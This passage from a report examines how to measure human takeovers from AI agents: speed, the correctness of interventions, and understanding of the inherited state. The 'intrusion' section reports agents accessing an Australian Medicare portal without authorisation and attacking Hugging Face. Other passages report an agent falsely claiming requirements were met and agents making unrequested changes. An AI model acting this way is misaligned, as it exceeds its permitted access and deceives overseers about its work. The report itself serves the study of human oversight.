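The final study was better controlled. The researchers recruited 12 new people and built an interface around the list, with links from each requirement and assumption to the relevant part of the agent's record. Each participant used both the new interface and the old one, and judged four finished answers with each, two right and two wrong. They said whether each answer was correct, then rated their confidence from 1 to 7. An on-screen timer turned red after five minutes.

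With the new interface, participants who correctly rejected a wrong answer did so in 230 seconds on average, down from 271. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues express the difference as Hedges' g, which compares the gap between two averages with the spread of individual results:

g = J × (average with new interface − average with old interface) / pooled standard deviation

The pooled standard deviation combines the spread in the two groups. J is a correction factor, slightly below 1, for the tendency of small samples to exaggerate an effect. Here the gap is −41 seconds and the pooled standard deviation is about 62 seconds, which gives −0.67 before the correction and −0.65 after. The minus sign means people took less time. The paper's thresholds are 0.2 for a small effect, 0.5 for a medium one and 0.8 for a large one.

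| Result in the final study | Old interface | New interface | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to reject a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Time per answer, all answers | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Correct judgements, all answers | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence when missing an error (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

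Accuracy hardly changed. The percentages correspond to 35 correct judgements out of 48 with the old interface and 37 with the new one. The averages in the paper add up only if participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, so the two extra correct judgements came from accepting more of the right answers.

Response time would also have been a poor way to identify the people who caught an error. With the new interface, participants took 230 seconds on average when they recognised a wrong answer and 234 seconds when they accepted one. With the old interface, the averages were 271 and 252 seconds. Participants' confidence would not have helped much either, because they became more confident in the errors they missed. The researchers suspect that the green check marks contributed to this. They had marked the requirements by hand, following the agent's own account, so they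 also gave check marks to requirements that the agent wrongly claimed to have met.

These results come from very few people. The interval for the 41-second saving includes zero, so the data are compatible with no saving, and the interval for confidence in missed errors only just excludes zero. The saving also covers only the errors people caught. In each condition, 11 of the 24 wrong answers have no discovery time because nobody noticed the error. Medical researchers handle this with survival analysis, which keeps patients in the data even if the event being studied hasn't happened to them by the end of the study. An evaluator can do something similar for takeovers from agents by reporting the share of faults people had noticed after one minute, after five minutes, and by the end.

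The participants also knew that their job was to look for errors, and they never had to stop an agent or repair anything. Their times therefore cover only the part of the first interval between starting to look and reaching a decision. For that part, the results support the premise that speed is not a substitute measure for quality.

### The case for speed

In some takeovers, acting quickly itself improves the outcome. Suppose an agent is emailing a wrong price to a shop's customers at 30 messages a minute. Someone who notices and reads the log for ten minutes before acting lets another 300 messages go out. The shop can't recall them, and some customers will already have ordered. Even a good correction would come too late for those 300 people, so an evaluator who ignored the delay would miss most of the damage.

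The same reasoning applies when an agent is still acting, when harm spreads after the first mistake, or when the next step can't be undone. AI agents can work quickly enough for this to matter. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that OpenAI's agents did much of the work of an inadvertent attack on the AI platform Hugging Face within 13 hours in July 2026. They also report that OpenAI conceded that early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

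This is a good argument for stopping an agent quickly, but a much weaker one for correcting its work quickly. The shop's employee can stop the emails without knowing why the price is wrong, and after that, ten minutes of reading does little harm. A person can do both things well by being fast in the second interval and slow in the third, but a single response time wouldn't show that.

But stopping an agent can also do harm. An agent halted while moving customer records between databases may leave some records in both and some in neither. A stop button that is safe to use during research can therefore do damage during a transfer, much as a full stop can be dangerous on a freeway. A person who halts the agent at every slight doubt will also score well on stopping time but get little use out of the agent. An evaluator who scores how fast people stop an agent also has to count unnecessary or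 badly timed stops.

### An intrusion that took weeks to notice

Quick reactions are of little use if nobody knows there is a problem. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for its models' unauthorised access to Australian government websites in June, during internal training and evaluation. One of the sites published statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance, and an agent researching medical spending had gained access to non-public files there. OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patient records, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

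Documents that the Australian government later tabled in parliament give most of the dates, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has documented the intrusion by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal | 83 |
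| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 14 September | The agency is checking the report and strengthening its systems | 87 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness | 88 |

This was a security response rather than a takeover, since nobody resumed the agent's research, but the intervals still apply. For the agency, the interval from fault to notice was 84 days, and protective work was under way three days later. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI began reviewing earlier runs and found the activity, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). By then the agent was apparently no longer running. If the agency's staff had needed one day instead of three, the total would have fallen from 87 days to 85.

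The dates also show a delay that the three intervals leave out because they describe one person's response. OpenAI knew about the intrusion at least 30 days before the agency, which had to repair the portal. When one group notices a fault and only another can correct it, an evaluator has to measure separately how long the first takes to tell the second. Otherwise the 30 days will look like a slow response by staff who did not yet know about the problem.

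The 84 days also don't measure how alert any one person was. According to Cyprus Mail, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would also examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach. A long first interval may mean that monitoring was poor, the fault was hard to see, or the person wasn't paying attention. To tell these apart, an evaluator can show several people the same fault on the same display. If almost all of them are slow to notice it, the display is the more likely cause.

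### Which intervals to score

In any task where an agent can go wrong without raising an alarm, a test should measure how long people take to notice a fault and the share of faults they never notice. These results are best interpreted as describing the person and the system together, because someone supervising three agents at once will notice less than an equally capable person watching one.

The time from notice to stop should be scored for speed only when the agent is still running and could do harm. The Copilot Studio agent that waits for a reviewer to supply a delivery date has already paused, so the reviewer should get no credit for stopping it sooner. When an agent is sending messages or deleting files, a few seconds may matter, and the score should be reported with the number of needless stops.

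The time from stop to correction is worth recording, but a shorter time shouldn't be scored as better by default. People may need a long pause to find a silent defect, an error that no failed test, alarm or message reveals. Rewarding speed would push them to rush, as Gold and colleagues saw drivers do with a five-second time budget.

A long pause is a sign of care when the agent has stopped, the harm is no longer growing, and the person is using the time to find out what they need to know. They might compare the agent's changes with the original request, run the program, or check which messages have already gone out. A log can show these checks, but it can also show someone repeatedly opening the same file without making progress, which can take just as long. In the final study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants who accepted wrong answers spent about as much time on them as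 those who rejected them. An evaluator therefore can't give credit for the length of a pause alone and also has to look at what the person did next.

Stopping the agent doesn't always stop its effects. If it has scheduled a payment to the wrong supplier for five o'clock, a person who takes over at half past four has a time budget of 30 minutes, just as a driver may have seven seconds to take over from an automated car. Reading for 20 minutes before cancelling the payment may be careful work, but after 40 minutes the payment will have gone through. How much checking to give up for speed depends on how much harm missing the deadline would do. Often the person can cancel or postpone the payment first and then read for as long as they need.

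## Whether the person made the right intervention

A person can stop an agent promptly, read its work for as long as the task allows, and still change the wrong line. The second premise of the argument for borrowing from driving research is that an evaluator can tell whether an intervention was right. When people take over from AI agents, this is easy in some tasks and very hard in others, partly because "right" can mean several things.

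### Four things "correct" can mean

Suppose an agent has written a program that totals the charges of each member of a club, and the program ignores refunds. The person who takes over can succeed or fail in four respects:

- **Need.** The person intervenes when something is wrong and leaves sound work alone. Here the totals are wrong, so the person should step in.
- **Diagnosis.** The person finds the actual fault, which is the missing refunds, and doesn't blame the way the program rounds.
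- **Remedy.** The person chooses a change that fits the fault. Making the program subtract refunds fits. Correcting one member's total by hand leaves the fault in place, and deleting the program throws away the parts that worked.
- **Execution.** The person carries out the change properly. Someone who means to subtract refunds but types a plus sign has chosen well and still left the totals wrong.

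People often manage one of these without the next. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) showed 22 people recordings of a browsing agent on web pages with "dark patterns", designs that push users into choices against their own interests. One page had a box ticked in advance that shared the user's data. Viewers let the recording run if they approved of what the agent was doing and skipped ahead if they didn't. They avoided the trick more often than people doing the same tasks themselves in 10 of the 16 designs, equally often in four and less often in two. For boxes ticked in advance, the avoidance rate was 80% for viewers and 33% for people doing the tasks themselves.

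Some of that improvement came from the agent, because the researchers had picked the most cautious of the six they tested. The viewers also often avoided a trick by ending the task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms without scrolling through them. They reported noticing slightly fewer dark patterns than people who worked alone. They did well on the measure of need, but many of them would have failed on diagnosis. The study did not test remedy or execution, because nobody took over from a live agent.

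One member of a team can also diagnose a problem and another repair it. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three experiments in which a human worked with several AI agents. The human detected 12% of the agents' errors in two of the experiments and 26% in the third, and made only one fix. In one case, the human noticed that the measurements had drifted towards one structure in the sample and away from another, and the agents then found and corrected a bias in how they were collecting data. Counting only completed repairs would have given the human no credit for this.

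A person who finds a fault still has to choose a remedy. The *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) proposes a way of recording joint work in which the reviewer of an agent's draft can approve it, reject it with a reason, edit it, abstain, or pass it to someone else. The record also shows whether an edit kept the agent's underlying decision. If an agent refuses an insurance claim and explains the refusal badly, a reviewer might mistakenly reverse a sound refusal that only needed a better explanation, or improve the explanation when the refusal itself was wrong.

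### Why a safe lane is easier to define than a good purchase

Driving researchers can usually define the right intervention before the experiment. The driver has to avoid the obstacle and end up in a free lane. Researchers can check this from the car's position, and the driver's preferences hardly matter.

*An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving* (2024) points out that drivers sometimes take over from an assistance system because they dislike its driving style. Only the driver can say whether such a takeover was needed.

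Cases like this are much more common with AI agents. One participant in the study by Tang and colleagues accepted the trash bags the agent had chosen, then looked at the page again and thought they might be too small. An evaluator who asked the participant at both moments whether the purchase needed correcting would have got opposite answers.

A report's purpose can change while somebody is writing it, so a person can be right to intervene even when the agent did what they asked. Suppose a manager asks an agent for a report on a supplier's late deliveries, and the agent counts them. Reading the draft, the manager realises that the value of the late goods matters more than their number, takes over and rewrites two sections.

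Programs have stated requirements more often, but developers leave many others unstated. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers who regularly used coding agents. One complained that an agent asked for a route from X to Y with a break at T will write T into the route, when a good solution would add a setting for the length of the break. The request didn't mention such a setting, so whether a developer who adds it is correcting a fault or expressing a preference depends on how much a competent programmer should infer.

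Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues likewise found that users' criteria for a correct answer were subjective and changed as they worked. An evaluator can partly address this by keeping a dated list of requirements and judging each intervention by the ones that applied when the person acted. For example, if a client decides on Tuesday to show prices without tax, a developer who put the tax back on Monday did nothing wrong.

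### An experiment with silent defects

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) followed people through most of the steps between receiving faulty work and repairing it. The 36 participants could all program in Python, most at an intermediate level. Each used a coding agent on six short tasks, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent delivered one correct program, one with a silent defect and one that failed visibly.

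The agent put its code straight into the file. Participants could read the code, edit it, run it on their own examples, or question the agent. They had to get the program through a set of automatic checks before handing it in. Programs with silent defects passed these checks from the start, while those with visible failures did not, and a comment pointed out the problem. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions and that passing them didn't guarantee the program met every requirement.

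The ignored refunds in the club example come from one of these tasks. Rerunning the example supplied with the task or testing a cancelled charge might not expose the defect. A test with a charge and an equal refund would expose it, because the total should then be zero.

One participant did nothing on a final silent-defect task, which left 71 cases. The researchers used logs, messages and test code to trace how far each one got:

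| Stage | Cases | Lost since the previous stage | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent delivered a silent defect | 71 | | |
| The participant made a check relevant to the task's requirements | 40 | 31 | 44% |
| The check produced evidence of the defect | 35 | 5 | 13% |
| The participant recognised the defect | 30 | 5 | 14% |
| The participant fixed it | 26 | 4 | 13% |

Participants fixed two more defects by other means, which makes 28 of 71, or 39%. (The paper gives two accounts of these. In one, both participants read and edited the code, and in the other, one of them got there through a general check.)

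Participants failed to fix the defect in 43 of the 71 cases. In 29 of these, they failed at the first step because they never made a relevant check. In six of those 29 cases they did nothing beyond the compulsory checks, and in the other 23 they only did something general, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. At each later step, participants failed in about one in seven or eight of the remaining cases. In five cases, the participant's own test exposed the defect, but the participant misread the result.

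The first three losses are failures of diagnosis. The last four cases are failures of remedy or execution, which the study doesn't separate. Someone who never examined the refunds needs help deciding what to test, while someone who knew exactly what was wrong but made a mistake in the repair needs help with Python. An evaluator who looked only at the final program would give both people a zero.

Participants' confidence was almost useless for judging whether they had dealt with the defect. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases they failed to fix. Time on the task was more informative, averaging 10.8 minutes when they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it. But the 10.8 minutes include the repair, so the gap exaggerates how much longer the successful participants spent looking.

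The share of defects that participants fixed varied widely with their skill and with the defect. Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Participants fixed the refund defect in 75% of cases, but they fixed a defect that merged back-to-back classes on a timetable in only 8%.

They also improved from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. In the first round, they recognised the defect in 11 of the 15 cases where they had produced evidence of it, compared with 19 of 20 in the second. Between the rounds, the researchers had shown them how their first three programs had done, and one participant said that these results had made them suspect a trap. People at work seldom get such a warning, so the first round is probably the better guide to ordinary practice.

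Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct program came in between. This at most suggests that a failure makes people vigilant and that one success removes that vigilance. The 11 cases came from six people, the tasks differed in difficulty, and participants did about equally well overall before and after a visible failure (39% and 40%). The counts also add up to 13 of 35, while 40% would be 14.

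This experiment tested how people review and correct an agent's work. The agent had finished its edit before the participant looked at it, so nobody took control in the middle of an action. Participants could also tell the agent to make the repair, and someone who did only that hasn't taken over in the sense used here. The figures are good evidence of how people find faults in work they inherit, but weaker evidence of how they would act while an agent is still running.

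Errors that look like good work also cause problems outside the laboratory. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies reported incidents. In 114 of the 152 incidents involving less autonomous systems, the error was in an output that looked correct. People had failed to catch or repair an error in all of these incidents, so the sample over-represents errors that are hard to see.

### Passing tests as proof of correctness

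Many of the developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues treated passing tests as a guarantee that an agent's code was correct. Agents produce a lot of code, and reading test results is far quicker than reading code that somebody else wrote. When a test failed, the developers used the failure to decide which part of the code to look at. The interviews took place in the summer of 2025, and 12 of the 17 developers worked for the same company, so the study doesn't show how common it is to rely on tests in this way.

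The habit is reasonable if the tests are good. One developer argued that if people reviewed the tests, and the tests captured everything the designer wanted, nobody would need to look at the code. This argument holds only if the tests cover every requirement that matters and people can tell whether they do.

In the experiment with silent defects, the tests didn't cover everything. One participant ran them, saw them pass and assumed the solution was correct, despite the warning in the instructions. Another noticed that the supplied example didn't mix capital and small letters, tested that case and found the defect.

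*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 86 Python programmers judged assertions, which are lines of code that automatically check whether a program's result is right. The programmers saw a function, a description of what it should do and an assertion written by a language model, and said whether the assertion was correct. They recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the faulty ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. Plain English explanations did not help overall. Explanations that left out one of the assertion's conditions led to more mistakes than exact ones did, and made programmers more confident than they were with no explanation.

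These programmers judged single lines and had nothing to take over or repair. Even so, the result makes it hard to believe that people can safely stop reading code once they have approved the tests. Evaluators also need to score takeovers with tests that the participant hasn't seen. Otherwise, anyone who works until the visible tests pass gets full marks, whatever else is wrong.

### Why some of the work must be sound

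People who know that every program contains a fault can do well by always changing something. An evaluator also has to give them work without faults to find out whether they intervene only when needed. Giving an AI agent a task that another agent has already solved tests the same thing.

Two functions in the study by Kaufman and colleagues show how misleading faulty work can be on its own. For one, which dealt with matching brackets, 82% of programmers spotted the faulty assertion. That looks excellent until one sees that 82% also rejected the correct one. For another, which listed the items two lists had in common, only 10% spotted the faulty assertion, and 8% rejected the correct one. The programmers were suspicious of one function and trusting of the other, and in neither case could they tell good from bad. (Only about 14 people on average judged each assertion.)

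Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell good from bad from the readiness to object. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which applies it to language models that check other systems' recommendations, calls it a hit when the checker rejects a flawed recommendation and a false alarm when the checker rejects a sound one. For takeovers, a hit is an intervention in faulty work, and a false alarm is an intervention in sound work. The ability to tell them apart is called sensitivity, or d′ ("d prime"):

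d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 1.28 and 10% becomes −1.28. Someone who intervenes equally often in faulty and sound work has a d′ of zero. Readiness to object is called the criterion, c:

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

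A negative c means that the person tends to intervene, and a positive c means that the person tends to leave things alone.

Take two invented developers, Ines and Tom, who each inherit 20 faulty and 20 sound pieces of work.

| | Ines | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Intervened in faulty work | 18 of 20 (90%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| Intervened in sound work | 12 of 20 (60%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |
| d′ | 1.28 − 0.25 = 1.03 | 0.52 + 1.28 = 1.81 |
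| c | −0.77 | 0.38 |

Tom is better than Ines at telling faulty work from sound work. Ines catches more faults, but mainly because she intervenes in most of what she sees, so she looks clearly better if only the faulty work is scored.

Ines may still be the person to choose in jobs where a missed fault does more than two and a half times as much harm as a needless intervention, because she catches four more faults than Tom and makes ten more needless interventions. That threshold depends on how much of the work is faulty, which in this example is half. If 50 pieces in every 1,000 were faulty, Ines would catch 45 of them and Tom 35, but Ines would intervene on 570 sound pieces and Tom on 95. A missed fault would then have to do more than 47 times as much harm as a needless intervention.

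Overall accuracy can hide such differences. If half the work is faulty, someone who intervenes in 90% of faulty cases and 40% of sound ones is right 75% of the time, and so is someone who intervenes in 60% and 10%. The two also have the same d′ and differ only in how much evidence they require before intervening. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that designers of AI advice should examine this threshold, because the way a system presents its advice may shift the threshold without changing accuracy.

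The formula for d′ gives no finite value when a rate is 0 or 1, because z is then infinite. *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022), in which people sorted pictures into safe and hazardous scenes, uses a common correction that replaces a rate of 0 with 0.5/n and a rate of 1 with (n − 0.5)/n, where n is the number of trials.

Small numbers of trials are a bigger problem. Even with 40 trials each, the 95% interval for the difference between Ines and Tom runs from about −0.55 to 2.1, so the data don't rule out that Ines is the better judge. Participants in the silent-defect experiment spent nearly eight minutes per case on average, and at that rate 40 trials would take each person more than five hours. Evaluators will usually have to pool results from many people and compare groups or interfaces instead of individuals.

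Pooled in this way, the results of Kaufman and colleagues give a d′ of about 0.6. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checking an AI system's assessments of teaching videos caught 44% of planted errors and raised false alarms on 10% of correct assessments, which gives a d′ of about 1.1. The tasks are too different to compare the two figures directly, but both are low for people whose job was to look for errors. Dissanayake and colleagues included 72 correct programs but don't report how often participants changed them needlessly, so d′ can't be calculated for their study.

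An evaluator also has to decide what counts as intervening. When the agent's work is correct, reading a file or running an extra test is still good practice. Only a change to the work or its effects should count as a false alarm.

Signal detection scores an intervention only by whether one was needed. Someone who "repairs" the rounding in the club's program is credited with a hit because the program was faulty, even though the refunds are still missing.

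### Overcorrection

Ines did harm by changing sound work. A person can also do harm by intervening in the right place but changing more than the fault requires. Such an overcorrection damages or discards sound work.

On the road, an excessive intervention is braking or swerving harder than the situation demands. Ansar and Farooq cite a rule under which a takeover is unsatisfactory if the car's combined peak acceleration passes 11 m/s². In an experiment by Gold and colleagues, drivers who took over stayed well below that limit on average, but their peak acceleration was more than twice that of people who were already driving. Comparing a takeover with what the situation required catches needlessly rough manoeuvres that a fixed limit misses, as well as dangerous ones.

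A needless rollback is the nearest equivalent with an AI agent. Suppose an agent has changed 12 files of an online shop, and one of the changes rounds prices wrongly. A developer who restores all 12 files to their earlier versions removes the fault and loses 11 good changes. Another developer corrects the single line. Both get a hit, both have removed the fault, and a test of the rounding passes in both cases. To tell them apart, the evaluator has to count what else they did:

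needless loss = sound changes discarded or damaged / sound changes inherited

The first developer scores 11/11, or 100%, and the second scores zero. *SecondChance* (2026), a benchmark of how AI agents recover from errors, makes a similar separation. Its annotators judge whether the wrong values have been corrected and, separately, whether the agent made any other change without the user's agreement. The same two questions can be used to assess a person.

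A complete rollback is sometimes the right remedy. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that redirecting an agent that had gone astray didn't work, so they would stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again. Discarding the 11 good changes matters little if the agent can redo them in three minutes, but it matters a lot if they took an afternoon of careful instructions. When changes depend on one another, or the person can't tell which are sound, restoring everything may be the smallest safe step. Counting files alone doesn't distinguish these cases, so an evaluator should weight the loss by the time needed to redo the work.

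The agent can also overcorrect when a person asks it to make the repair. Developers in the same interviews said they had to review the code again after every fix, because the agent might have made unnecessary changes elsewhere. Such changes count against the result of the takeover, but against the person only if he or she accepted them without checking them.

### When nobody knows the right answer

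All of these scores depend on somebody knowing which parts of the work were faulty. For a purchase or a report, there may be nobody who knows, in which case the score merely replaces the user's opinion with the evaluator's. Driving researchers face the same problem, and *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain* (2025) proposes a measure of takeover quality for cases without a known correct result. For agent tasks, evaluators have three partial answers.

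Evaluators can plant the faults themselves. They then know what went wrong and when, which makes need and diagnosis easy to score. But the result depends heavily on the faults chosen. Dissanayake and colleagues found that people fixed the silent refund defect three times in four but the silent timetable defect only one time in twelve, a difference their pilot sessions had not revealed. Evaluators should therefore use many different faults, preferably copied from real agent logs, and report the results for each. The work may also contain faults the evaluator didn't plant and doesn't know about, and a participant who repairs one of these deserves credit.

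When work has no single right version, the evaluator can write a checklist of requirements in advance. The report on late deliveries might have to cover January to June, give a source for every figure and define "late". An intervention is right if it meets a requirement the agent had missed and breaks none the agent had met. The evaluator can then judge those parts of the report as easily as a program. But a checklist contains only what its author thought of, and a dull, useless report can satisfy every item. Preferences are especially hard to list because people may discover them only when the agent goes against them, like the shopper who turned out to care about the brand of toothpaste. Interventions that express such newly discovered preferences should be counted separately, since they are neither hits nor false alarms.

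Finally, experts can rate interventions without knowing who made them or which interface the person used. They should also not know the outcome, because a sensible decision can end badly. The annotators for *SecondChance* had to judge each action by the information available at that moment, and experts should judge interventions the same way.

Experts can agree closely when they have clear rules. In *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026), an independent annotator and an automated overseer with fixed rules judged whether 60 agent runs needed intervention. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.90:

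kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa is sensitive to small slips. In a second set of 60 runs, it rose from 0.79 to 0.92 after the researchers corrected three verdicts in which the annotator had pressed the wrong key.

High agreement between raters shows that they can apply a rule consistently, but the rule may be poor. Experts can also all miss the same fault. Those in EduPanel overlooked more than half of the planted errors, and Kaufman and colleagues found no evidence that experienced programmers judged assertions better than others did. Raters therefore need more than the participant had, such as hidden test results and enough time to use them.

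Even well-informed experts will sometimes disagree about whether a manager should have rewritten a section or a shopper should have changed the order. The evaluator can then mark as wrong only the interventions that none of the experts would defend. An evaluator can recognise a right intervention almost as surely as a driving researcher can when the task is a program with fixed requirements and a planted fault, but for purchases and reports, the evaluator can often recognise only a clearly wrong one.

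## Whether the person understood the state of the task

A driver who takes over can see most of what matters by looking at the road and the mirrors, although this takes time. Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020) cite research in which visually distracted drivers needed about seven seconds to regain awareness of their situation. A person who opens an agent's half-finished work can see its current state but often not how it got there. The files don't show which repairs the agent tried and abandoned, what it assumed, or which emails it sent. The third premise, that the person can see the inherited state, is therefore much less safe to assume for AI agents than for cars.

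### What the person has to recover

Suppose an agent is organising a training day for 40 employees, and a manager takes over halfway through. The manager needs to know about five things:

- **Completed steps** are the parts the agent has finished. It has booked a room for 14 May.
- **Commitments** are decisions that later work has to respect, including the agent's assumptions. The agent has promised a speaker the ten o'clock slot and has assumed that nobody needs a hotel.
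- **Failed attempts** are things the agent tried without success. It rejected a cheaper venue because the building had no step-free entrance.
- **Open steps** are what remains to be done. Nobody has ordered lunch.
- **Outside effects** are changes beyond the agent's own files. The agent has paid a deposit and emailed 40 invitations.

A draft programme in a shared folder might show the room and the speaker's slot but not the venue that had been rejected, so a manager who came across that venue might try to switch to it. The draft also wouldn't show whether the invitations had gone out, so the manager might send them again or not at all. An evaluator who saw only the second batch could blame carelessness, even though the manager had no way of knowing about the first.

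### Four records of the same unfinished work

The most direct experiment on this problem used AI agents in place of people. In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) measured rediscovery cost, the extra work a successor has to do because the record of the earlier work is missing or unclear.

The researchers took 75 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real programming problems with hidden tests that check whether a program has been fixed. A coding agent built on the model Qwen began each task. The researchers froze its files at up to three points: after its first change to the program, after its first test result following a change, and after its first change following a failed test. All 75 tasks reached the first two points and 31 reached the third, which made 181 interruption points.

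A successor agent then continued from each point. It always received the original problem and the frozen files, and the researchers varied what else it got:

- **Files only:** nothing more.
- **Full log:** every command, result and edit up to the interruption.
- **Summary notes:** a free-form account that a model had written from the log.
- **Structured notes:** a form with fixed fields, such as the changed files, the latest test result, remaining doubts and the recommended next step.

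Because the files were identical, the researchers could attribute consistent differences to the record. They used three models as successors across 2,172 runs. In the results below, an event is one action by the agent or one result returned by a tool.

| Successor | Measure | Files only | Full log | Summary notes | Structured notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Median events | 99 | 41 | 53 | 55 |
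| | Tasks solved | 46.4% | 52.5% | 51.4% | 50.8% |
| Gemma | Median events | 49 | 21 | 33 | 39 |
| | Tasks solved | 42.5% | 49.2% | 44.2% | 43.6% |
| Devstral | Median events | 175 | 73 | 123 | 125 |
| | Tasks solved | 34.3% | 49.2% | 43.6% | 44.8% |

Records of the earlier work cut the median number of events by 20 to 59%. They also cut the total text the successors processed by 42 to 63%, even though the full log made the first prompt about 12 times as long. Successors with only the files started with less text but processed more later, because they repeated tests and had to work out again what the first agent had meant to do.

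The medians somewhat overstate the savings. Most of the reductions shrank when KC and Budathoki compared each run with the files-only run from the same interruption point. For Gemma with structured notes, the 95% interval ran from 1% to 18%, so that saving may be tiny.

The records had a smaller and less consistent effect on whether the successor solved the task. Qwen solved 95 of 181 tasks with the full log and 84 without it. It solved 17 tasks only with the log and six only without it. The gains from notes were statistically significant for Devstral but not for Qwen or Gemma. The p-values were not corrected for multiple comparisons, so borderline results such as Qwen's gain from the log (p = 0.035) deserve some caution.

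A record especially helped Devstral when the first agent had already seen a test fail and responded to it. At those 31 points, Devstral solved 6 tasks with the files alone and 12 with the full log. The files showed the latest change but not the failure that had prompted it.

Even a good record can mislead. KC and Budathoki found that some successors trusted a mistaken interpretation in the record and continued with the wrong approach. Some notes left out a warning or the exact test command, and some full logs contained so many dead ends that the successor spent effort sorting them out. A low event count could therefore mean that the successor understood the work quickly, or that it believed a wrong note and skipped the checks that would have exposed the error.

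### Finishing work and leaving finished work alone

KC and Budathoki ran the hidden tests on the frozen files from all 181 interruption points. At 110 points, the program still needed to be completed. At another 61, it already passed, so the successor only had to keep it passing. At the remaining ten, the first agent had broken something that used to work.

A successor can earn the label "solved" by finishing the first kind of task or by leaving the second kind intact. These require almost opposite behaviour, and Devstral's results show what happens when an evaluator adds them together:

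| Devstral's successful takeovers | Files only | Summary notes |
|---|---|---|
| Unfinished tasks completed | 15 of 110 | 18 of 110 |
| Finished tasks still working at the end | 47 of 61 | 60 of 61 |
| Broken programs repaired | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| All successes | 62 of 181 (34.3%) | 79 of 181 (43.6%) |

Thirteen of the 17 additional successes with the notes came from Devstral leaving working programs intact. With only the files, it had ruined 14 such programs. The overall figures therefore overstate how much the notes helped Devstral finish other agents' work.

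People may make the same mistake, because someone who doesn't know a job is finished has good reason to keep working on it. An evaluator should therefore stop some tasks when only checking remains, and report those results separately. This extends the earlier advice to include sound work in a test, since the person must now recognise that the work is complete as well as correct.

### Knowing the state and acting on it

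In *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs*, Li, Maeda and colleagues (2026) tested separately whether a successor can find what matters in earlier work and whether it continues the work properly. Their test set, HSC-Bench, has 1,039 tasks, in which AI models again take over from an AI agent.

In 300 of the tasks, the successor learns about a coding agent's first ten actions and has to name the files and lines that matter for the problem. The score, F1, penalises both missed lines and irrelevant ones:

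F1 = 2 × relevant lines named / (all lines named + all relevant lines)

In one task, GPT-5.4 named 44 lines, and 41 of them were among the 55 relevant ones, so its score was (2 × 41)/(44 + 55), or 0.83. Most scores were far lower. GPT-5.4 averaged 0.075 when it received the last part of the agent's transcript and 0.229 when it received a structured record of the same length. On average, the transcript excerpts contained 12.6% of the relevant file locations the agent had come across, while the structured records contained 93.0%.

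The other 739 tasks test continuation. Li and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to generate and screen the candidates, so that model's own scores may not be typical. In one kind of task, an agent handling a customer's order has already updated the address, and the successor has to report the state of the order without updating the address again. Each task has 8 to 17 yes-or-no requirements, and its score is the share of them that the successor meets.

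Li and colleagues reported the mean score across all tasks and the all-criteria pass rate, which is the share of tasks in which the successor met every requirement. With the structured record instead of the transcript, GPT-5.4's mean score rose from 89.7 to 92.8 and its pass rate from 44.7% to 52.1%.

The mean score and the pass rate are far apart because a successor that meets nine requirements out of ten scores 90 but fails the task. Suppose a successor has a 93% chance of meeting each of ten requirements, independently of the others. Its mean score would be 93, but its chance of meeting all ten would be 0.93¹⁰, or about 48%. Real mistakes tend to cluster, so the calculation is only an illustration.

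The mean score and the pass rate can move in opposite directions. With the structured record, the model Kimi K2 had a lower mean score (79.5 instead of 82.8) but a higher pass rate (36.5% instead of 27.5%). It completed more tasks without a mistake but did worse on some of the others.

A high mean matters little if the one missed requirement is that a payment has already gone out. But the pass rate depends heavily on which requirements the evaluator includes. When Li and colleagues added one check on how successors reported an order's status, the structured record went from an advantage to a disadvantage for five of the six models, although most of those differences could be due to chance. An evaluator should settle the list of requirements before the test and report the mean, the pass rate, and which requirements people missed.

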